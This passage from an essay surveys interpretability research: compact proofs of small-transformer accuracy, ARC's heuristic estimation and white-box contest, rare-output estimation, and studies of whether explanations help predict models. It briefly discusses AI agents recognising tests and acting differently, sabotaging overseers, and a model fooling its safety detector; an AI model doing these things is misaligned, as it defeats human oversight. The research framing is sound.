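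The argument is convincing for contracts of that kind but weaker as a general claim. Consider the contract that f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 never exceeds 4 on the unit square. We can prove this from the coefficients without running the model. A defender could point out that anyone who has the formula can run it, but the trust came from the algebra. Shen's own list of admissible evidence includes proofs that link a model's architecture to its behaviour, which count as reasoning under the reasoning definition. Shen is mainly objecting to the demand that people understand how a model works before they trust it.

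Whether black-box access is sufficient depends on how much work we allow. Someone who could run a model on every possible input would know everything about its behaviour, so black-box access would be sufficient for any contract about behaviour. By the same standard, the person with four years and a pencil understands GPT-2. If we require the work to be feasible in one case, we should require it in the other, and then testing alone usually can't show that a model meets a contract with the word "never" in it.

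Determinism doesn't remove the problem of test recognition either. A test and a real task are different inputs, so a deterministic model can treat them differently every time. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the open road, which was also a black-box experiment. Sampling from real use can therefore work where staged tests fail. Such sampling is harder for an AI agent that hasn't been released. Testers can give it recorded tasks, but once it does something the original agent didn't, they have to invent the outside world's response, and the agent may detect that it is invented.

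Shen allows for contracts like this, where testers lack samples or cannot state the task precisely, and says they must then infer the model's behaviour from indirect evidence. Shen also concedes that interpretability can get more out of less data and cope better with vague contracts. Those concessions apply to most of what people want from a powerful agent, such as never sabotaging its overseers. Shen's warning that an explanation may itself be untrustworthy also applies here. For example, the explanations from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders include some false details. For such agents, black-box evidence is too weak to suffice, and the verifiers that could replace it with proof still work only on networks thousands of times smaller.

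## Proofs and estimates worked out from the weights

If reasoning about a model has to take less work than running it, researchers can measure how well they reason. They compare what an argument from the weights establishes with what running the model establishes, using the same amount of computation for each.

Running the model is hard to beat. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of its inputs and testers try n inputs at random. The failure rate they see typically differs from p by about the standard error:

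√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If an event has a probability of 0.5, 10,000 runs estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.005, however large the model is. But an event with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs, and estimating its probability to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. An argument from the weights is therefore most useful when someone needs a guarantee or when the event is rare.

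### Proving how often a small transformer is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random starting weights. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, and four was the longest length at which the researchers could feasibly test every one. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

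Testing a model on every sequence proves its exact accuracy while treating it as a black box, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The researchers wanted shorter proofs of a lower bound on accuracy, so they first worked out how the models find the largest number.

Each model has one attention head, a component that gives every number in the sequence a weight and passes on the weighted mixture. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 20, 61, 63, the number 63 therefore gets 92% of the total weight, about 12 times as much as 61, and the two small numbers get almost nothing. The head copies the mixture to the output, so the model outputs 63. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head have little effect on the output.

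This structure makes most of the 16.8 million checks unnecessary. For example, the right answer for the sequence 10, 40, 50, 20 is 50, and we want to know its lead over some wrong answer. If we ignore the order of the numbers and multiply the lead by the total attention weight, which is positive, we get a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. Each term also depends on the last number, which is 20 in all the sequences here. The sum for 10, 40, 50, 20 is therefore halfway between the sums for 10, 10, 50, 20 and 40, 40, 50, 20. If those are 6 and 2, the sum for the mixed sequence is 4, so 50 also leads there.

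Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. By also assuming the worst-case order and reusing intermediate results, Gross and colleagues cut the work to about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence would take. The proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average across the models. The remaining 4.7% are sequences that the proof can't settle and must count as errors.

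Still shorter proofs avoid checking every three-number combination by analysing parts of the model separately and assuming the worst about each. The resulting bound can be lower than necessary, because the worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose the lead is A + B, and both depend on a number y. When y is 0, A is 0 and B is between 9 and 11. When y is 1, A is 10 and B is between −1 and 1. The lead is never below 9, but adding the worst A to the worst B gives −1. Gross and colleagues fix this with the "mean+diff trick", which moves B's average for each y into A. A is then always 10, what remains of B is at least −1, and the bound rises to 9. The trick helps when one part varies a lot with y and little with anything else, and they knew from studying the mechanism that their model had such a part.

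| Proof | Operations (rounded to a power of 2) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Analyse parts separately, with the trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Analyse parts separately, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first two rows are one strategy each, and the researchers tried 100 variants of the separate analysis, for 102 strategies in all. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Some of the cruder variants guaranteed only about three right answers per million sequences, far worse than random guessing.

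The tightness of the bound also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single direction that tracks the size of the number. On average, that direction was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varied between models. The same proof gave a tighter bound for models with a higher ratio, although the ratio accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend.

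Sampling ten thousand random sequences would give an accuracy of 99.92%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, which is more precise than any of the short proofs. The proofs add certainty, because their bounds can't be the result of a lucky sample.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The researchers need to make the argument only once, and can then run the program on all 151 models. If they have misunderstood a model, the program returns a low number, which is still a valid lower bound on accuracy.

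*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, by how tight a bound it supports and how little computation the proof needs. This would penalize the flexible maps that scored perfectly on random networks in interchange tests. If a map performs the computation attributed to the network, it would have to appear in the proof, and the computation needed to check it would count against the explanation. For a lookup table with 1,000 entries, I expect the proof to be about as long as checking every entry.

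In the experiments, shorter proofs went with greater understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues counted the free numbers that each proof strategy leaves unexplained and that must be filled in by measurement. Trying every sequence leaves about a billion, one for each possible output on each sequence, while the proof with three different numbers leaves about 16,000. The proofs also revealed something about the model. Replacing the direct path's contribution with its average hardly changed the bound, which showed that this path depends little on the last number in the sequence. But the researchers say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

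### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to extending these proofs further is the part of a network that nobody can explain. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix by its strongest direction, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

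Suppose a calculation leaves 10,000 unexplained terms, each of size 0.001, and the right answer leads by 1. If the signs of the terms are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1, which is too small to change the answer. But a proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 10. The prover can rule this out by multiplying the matrices in full, which is the work the short proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, of a kind people could follow, of why such errors don't accumulate across layers.

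Their models had one layer and did one simple task. Later researchers proved useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and more general group operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reviews these results and identifies the key bottleneck for larger models as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. *Crosscoders* are related to sparse autoencoders but learn features across several layers.

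Automation has gone further for a narrower kind of guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the whole model throughout a region of inputs. A circuit can have this guarantee without anyone understanding it.

### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, had already proposed a weaker standard than proof. In the example with 10,000 leftover terms, most people would bet on a total near 0.1 because they have no reason to think the signs agree. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to make this reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. In a *heuristic argument*, one treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate.

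The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a numerical case. Suppose a program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Observing even one such case would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. (Three million gives only a rough answer, since a million runs have a 37% chance of containing no example of a given condition.)

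The estimate can also be badly wrong. If the first two conditions turn out to always occur together, the probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher. New information can't overturn a correct proof this way. Christiano and colleagues pose the open problem of finding a general procedure, a heuristic estimator, that accepts sensible uses of this reasoning but rejects spurious ones, such as pushing an estimate up by pointing out only the connections that raise it.

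Researchers have applied both standards to the same task. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu, who worked with the Center, tried to estimate heuristically how much probability a model that picks the largest number places on the right answer. Gross and colleagues suggest that moving from worst-case proofs to heuristic guarantees might avoid the problem of accumulating errors.

### Rare outputs in language models

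The first test on language models was less favourable to reasoning from a model's internals. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two families of methods for estimating how often a small transformer would rank a particular token first when its inputs came from a specified distribution, such as hexadecimal text or Spanish. It tested them on tokens that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

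Importance sampling runs the model on inputs chosen to make the event common, then corrects the estimate for that choice. Suppose researchers draw inputs from a distribution that makes every triggering input 100,000 times as likely as usual, and the event occurs in a tenth of the runs. The estimate is 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton tried two versions, both of which use the model's gradients to find inputs likely to trigger the event.

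Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations near the output, and estimates how often the activations would be extreme enough to produce the rare token. The better version splits each recorded activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 10,000 runs into 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even though none of the runs did.

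Importance sampling had the lowest average error. In one set of results, averaged over eight input distributions, its two versions had error scores of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 for the better extrapolation method and 6.5 for a constant guess. In another set, the corresponding scores were 3.2, 3.2, 4.9 and 6.9. On every distribution in both sets, the better importance sampler had lower error than both extrapolation methods. Neither sampler was reliably better than the other. On hexadecimal text in the second set, one scored 2.0 and the other 6.8.

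All four methods run the model. Importance sampling is not purely black-box, because it uses gradients from inside the network, but its final answer is still a weighted count of observed outputs. The experiment therefore showed that access to the internals helps testers choose what to run, but not that they could avoid running the model.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found faults in both families. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because the parts it treats as independent are only uncorrelated and because language models occasionally produce extreme activations. The paper's own method splits the path to a rare event into stages. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the cases from the one before, the final probability is one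 in a million, and each tenth is easy to measure. The paper also proposes a new way to score estimates, because a scoring rule for rare events must account for both missed dangers and false alarms.

### The matching sampling principle

After studying rare outputs, the Center turned to simpler networks and a more ambitious goal. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well and with the same computation. Sampling with 1/ε² runs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. A mechanistic estimator must achieve an error no larger than this in about the time those runs would take, and it may use an explanation of the network that is roughly no longer than the network itself.

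The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, while sampling generalizes from examples. Suppose a simple argument implies that a circuit's average output is 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an average near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be corrected only for those 100 inputs, out of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, and would stay near 0 until there was a structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

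A mechanistic estimator can run the model. In the Center's example, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 random runs, which bring the standard error down to half a percentage point. But if the circuit's structure shows that only the first ten bits matter, running all 1,024 settings of those bits gives the exact average. These runs differ from black-box experiments because reasoning about the structure extends their results to all the other inputs.

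The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The Center now requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions from a large family. It also wants a method for building the explanation during training that takes no more computation than the training itself.

The Center's researchers point out that the conjecture implies someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies. They argue that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. This is plausible if an adequate explanation is already available, but finding one may be much harder than playing the games.

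### An average without a single run

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a function such as ReLU. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The task is to calculate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

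We can calculate the mean output of a single ReLU neuron by hand. Suppose it has weights 3 and 4 on two independent normal inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the mean output is 5 ÷ √(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this mean by sampling would need about 21,000 runs for a standard error of 1%.

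Later layers are harder because the outputs of the first layer are no longer normal or independent. The algorithm therefore carries forward a summary of their distribution, made up of quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two activations X and Y, for example,

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

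Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. At each layer, the algorithm calculates the new cumulants up to order K from the weights and the previous layer's cumulants. Raising K usually improves the estimate but takes more computation. The algorithm treats the higher-order connections it discards as negligible, which is a more refined form of the presumption of independence.

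For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional only to n/ε² if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often runs slower than sampling because nobody has optimised its code.

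The algorithm's advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. The researchers changed the last step of four-layer networks so that the average output became the probability of exceeding a high threshold. With the computation needed for 5,695 ordinary runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm still had an error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. To check these estimates, the researchers ran each network about 17 billion times.

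Such estimates could also change how developers train models. Training on examples does not push a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in them. If developers could calculate the disaster's probability from the weights, they could adjust the weights to lower that probability without seeing the disaster happen. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another by minimising an error calculated from the weights. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

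The results depend heavily on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular high-order connections can matter a lot, and the algorithm discards them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The inputs also have to come from a distribution with a known formula, and nobody has one for the messages people send to a chatbot.

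### A contest with sampling

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center invited others to improve on its algorithms. Contestants received random networks and a limit on computation, and had to estimate the average outputs of the last layer by any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Center said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

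The first main round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and allowed enough computation for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs. AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, reported in its announcement *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

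Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (depth ÷ width)ᴷ, which would explain why the shape matters so much. The ratio of depth to width was 1/8 in the first round and 1/64 in the second, so with K = 3 the bound falls by a factor of 8³, or 512. In September, a one-person team in about tenth place published a method of this kind in *Everything we tried*. The method used about a quarter of the allowed computation, and the entrant did not expect to catch the leaders.

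*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a contestant's survey of the first round, written with the help of a language model. It describes a mechanistic estimator that cut the squared error by 77% compared with the Center's method at K = 3. The estimator's error was still about eight times that of running the networks on a carefully spaced set of inputs. Many of the strong samplers also used the weights, for example to skip neurons that would never be active. One leading entry calculated the ninth-layer averages analytically and used them to correct its sampled answer, which reduced the error by 17.6%.

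These results are consistent with the conjecture, which says only that a good enough mechanistic method exists. But they are evidence that no such method will soon outperform running the model on deep networks, even random ones. For now, combining the two approaches seems more promising than refusing on principle to run the model.

### Small networks that nobody can explain

Even tiny networks are hard to analyze once trained. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The Center has spent the most time on those that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

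The smallest of the three networks it describes has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and the Center can explain why. The difference between its two outputs has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on the region the inputs fall in. In the regions where the inputs can be nearly equal, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal, which happens about once in 2π × 2,048 tries, or 13,000. Measuring an error rate this low by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

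The Center also applies a stricter test, *surprise accounting*, which adds up how unlikely an explanation's facts would be by chance. A fact with a one-in-two chance counts as one bit. Here the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients add 4, and the two close agreements add 11 each, for a total of 40. The Center considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks 40 plausibly meets that standard.

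The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to roughly match the efficiency of sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The third has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found meanings for some of its neurons. When the network reads a number x, two of them, u and v, update approximately like this:

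new u = ReLU(u + v) and new v = ReLU(x − u − v)

Starting from zero, the sequence 3, 5, 4 gives u = 0 and v = 3, then u = 3 and v = 2, then u = 5 and v = 0. U is the largest number before the latest one, and v is the amount by which the latest exceeds it (both treat negative numbers as zero). A third neuron computes the largest number so far minus the latest input, and two more do the same with one position left out. Leaving out a position helps find the second largest number, because the maximum changes when the largest number is left out. Using the same idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

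They still can't calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling estimates it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and small errors in the approximate descriptions matter more as the neurons get more complicated. The Center would regard matching sampling's efficiency on this network as a major breakthrough, and has posed it as an open challenge.

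Finding convincing meanings for five neurons is progress under the labelling definition. Under the reasoning definition, those meanings explain how the network could do the task, but not why it succeeds 95.3% of the time instead of 80% or 99%. Explaining that rate requires accounting for the unlabelled neurons and the errors in the labels.

### What people still have to supply

In the random networks, by contrast, the neurons have learned nothing, so there are no concepts to find. An algorithm can still calculate the networks' average outputs and some of their rare ones. None of the steps uses a label, and the Center expects this to remain true of trained networks. It imagines explanations written in a formal language for an algorithm to read. They could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The Center calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps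 not "interpretability".

Whether such an explanation makes a network interpretable under the reasoning definition depends on whether a machine may do the reasoning. The same is true of a verifier's proofs.

Compact proofs depend more on people. Researchers had to notice that one direction in the transformers tracks the size of a number and that the head copies what it attends to, and then design proofs around those facts. The labels "size" and "copy" helped them find the proof, but the finished calculation doesn't use either label, so replacing them with random strings would leave every bound unchanged.

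In both approaches, people also choose the question. For a powerful agent, the Center proposes to estimate the probability that a separate detector, perhaps built from other AI models, would classify an output as catastrophic. The calculation can work without labels on the internal nodes, but the detector's classifications have to match what people mean by a catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The estimated probability of an alarm would then be correct but low, even though a catastrophe was likely.

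## Whether understanding the parts helps people predict the model

Proofs and mechanistic estimates can work without labels, but people who label a network's parts usually hope the labels will help someone predict what the network will do. For example, a person who knows that a node tracks rain should make better guesses about the model's behaviour in wet weather. Researchers test this empirical claim by asking people, or other models, to predict a model's outputs with and without an explanation.

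### Simulation tasks

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their real job, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, so the participants can be laypeople. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal proxy, such as sparsity, preferably one that human experiments have already validated. Interchange intervention accuracy and the correlation between a label's predictions and a neuron's values are both functionally grounded.

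Simulation tasks are human-grounded. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change to get a different output. Later experimenters usually change the input themselves and ask for the new output, which is easier to score. For example, if a model refuses a loan to someone with two missed payments, they might ask whether it would still refuse if that applicant had missed none.

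A good score doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the person might have guessed correctly without it. The test therefore needs a control. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two conditions as

prediction without the explanation = P(x, y, x′)

prediction with the explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the predictor, x the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the changed input and e the explanation. The first prediction uses only black-box evidence, so any improvement in the second comes from e.

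### Early experiments with people

The largest of the early studies used a linear model simple enough for anyone to work through by hand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions on nearly every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in how the model was presented. In the first two experiments, the groups that had the model's help first practised on ten apartments and saw its prediction for each, so the black-box groups serve as a control that had seen input-output examples.

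In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, seeing a model's coefficients helped people guess its predictions only when there were few of them. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed more accurately than the other groups did, but those who saw all the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worse than the other groups taken together.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000 and ignored the number of bedrooms per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who saw a black box, and a second experiment with rescaled prices gave the same result. A careful reader could have foreseen the error from the coefficients, but the detail apparently distracted people from the odd layout.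 When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on neural networks that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. The 32 undergraduates who took part gave over 2,100 responses. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. Students saw no explanations for the test inputs, because many explanations reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal also balanced inputs the model got right with inputs it got wrong, so that students could not succeed just by doing the task well themselves.

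Two methods significantly improved students' accuracy at predicting the model. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. Explanations that compared an input with a typical case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, from about 63%. The 95% margins of error were nearly as large as the gains, at 8.83 and 8.55 points. These were the only significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

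The students always saw the examples without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the gains. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by assigning different people to each condition. Its 1,150 online participants learned to predict image classifiers from examples, some of which came with heat maps of the pixels that mattered most. One control group got no heat map, and another got an irrelevant one.

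| What the classifier did | Average accuracy without a heat map | With the most useful heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told huskies from wolves by the background | 62% | 82% |
| Sorted leaves | 75% | 85% |
| Sorted everyday photographs, half of them wrongly | 60% | 60% |

The husky classifier relied on snow and grass, and a heat map shows this immediately. In the photographs, the heat maps showed which pixels mattered but not what the classifier had recognised in them. Standard measures of how faithfully a heat map reflects the classifier did not predict whether the map would help people.

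These experiments used older, mostly small models and explanations based on inputs that already had names or were visible in a picture. They show that information about a model can improve people's predictions of it, but they don't test whether labels on internal nodes do.

### Labels on a classifier's concepts

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the labelling definition. They extracted directions from the last hidden layer of text classifiers, using sparse autoencoders and several older techniques, and described each direction mainly by the five words that activated it most. They then had a language model predict the classifier's outputs with or without those descriptions. The study used three language models as predictors and covered thousands of combinations of settings, which made it far larger than would have been practical with people.

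When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", the descriptions made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini, the main predictor, seems to have ignored them and done the classification itself. When the researchers gave the classes names like "Class_0", the descriptions clearly helped. Some of that gain may be less impressive because the descriptions could help identify the classes without helping predict the classifier's mistakes. For example, words about operations would show that Class_0 means surgeons, but not where the classifier gets the answer wrong.

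The choice of directions also mattered. Across all settings, sparse autoencoders ranked above no explanation, but principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below it. So labeling badly chosen directions can be less helpful than giving no explanation. Poché and colleagues compare methods by rank because scores from different settings aren't comparable, so their results show which explanations help more often but not by how much.

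### Explanations that models write

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Most of the questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, came from real records. The two questions in each pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the explaining model's answer to the second question after seeing the first question and its answer, once with the explanation and once without.

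The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. To compare cases with different baselines, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the most that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 79%, for instance, is a normalised gain of 30%. The models' values ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

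Most of this gain is available without knowledge of the model's internals. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written after giving the same answer. The outside model had no access to the first model's activations or weights, but its explanations were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with outside ones, and the other families showed smaller differences. A plausible reason for the answer therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The researchers take the remainder as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

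Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

People seem to gain much less from such explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When models acted as judges in the same study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and about 30 for a weaker one.

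The sample of volunteers is too small to rule out either no benefit or a moderate one. But the jump in confidence is concerning because people who feel they understand a model may check it less. The results also cast doubt on using models as stand-ins for human participants, because the model judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

### Labels from inside a language model

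*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether internal labels help predict a language model. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find out what caused it. In one case, a line of code defined a function with parameters called "max" and "min". The open model Gemma-3-27B gave the function's range of return values as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently caused the error.

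They turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, true claims came from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. An AI predictor then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The control predictor saw only the conversation and the claim. Other predictors could also make as many as five requests to a tool that read the target model's activations.

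They tested three tools. Sparse autoencoders returned labelled features, natural language autoencoders returned descriptions of activations, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, returned answers. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

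| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Opus as the predictor, changing the number of requests or the number of tokens read per request moved the score by no more than 0.012 from the control. A second target model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

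The predictors did use what the tools returned. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on those that had one, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned listing famous streamers, which was plausible because xqc is one. The predictor therefore concluded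 that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

The thermostat example showed this problem with labels. We can label two nodes correctly without knowing how one affects the other, and we need to know that to predict what an edit will do.

The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, as in Anthropic's audit of the hidden biases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. In ordinary conversations, the cause of a behaviour is usually a detail of the prompt, which the control can read too.

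They also questioned how much natural language autoencoders had contributed to the method's best-known successes. They described four behaviours from that work to two older Claude models, without any data from inside the network, and asked for likely causes. For the unexpected replies in Russian, one model included the correct cause in its first three guesses in ten of ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. An investigator would still need evidence to choose among the guesses, but producing them did not require access to the activations.

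Black-box evidence, by contrast, improved prediction. Training on 36,824 claims with known answers made Qwen3-8B far better at predicting its own behaviour, with scores within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. Access to its own internals seems to have given it no advantage, because a Llama model trained on the same kind of data predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. This conflicts with the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report, though they used a different task and found only a small effect.

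The negative result covers tools that read and describe activations, but not descriptions of circuits, meaning how parts affect one another. The predictors also couldn't intervene on the model, because an intervention might come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The best possible score is unknown, since some of the effects may be unpredictable without running the model.

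### When ordinary examples cannot decide

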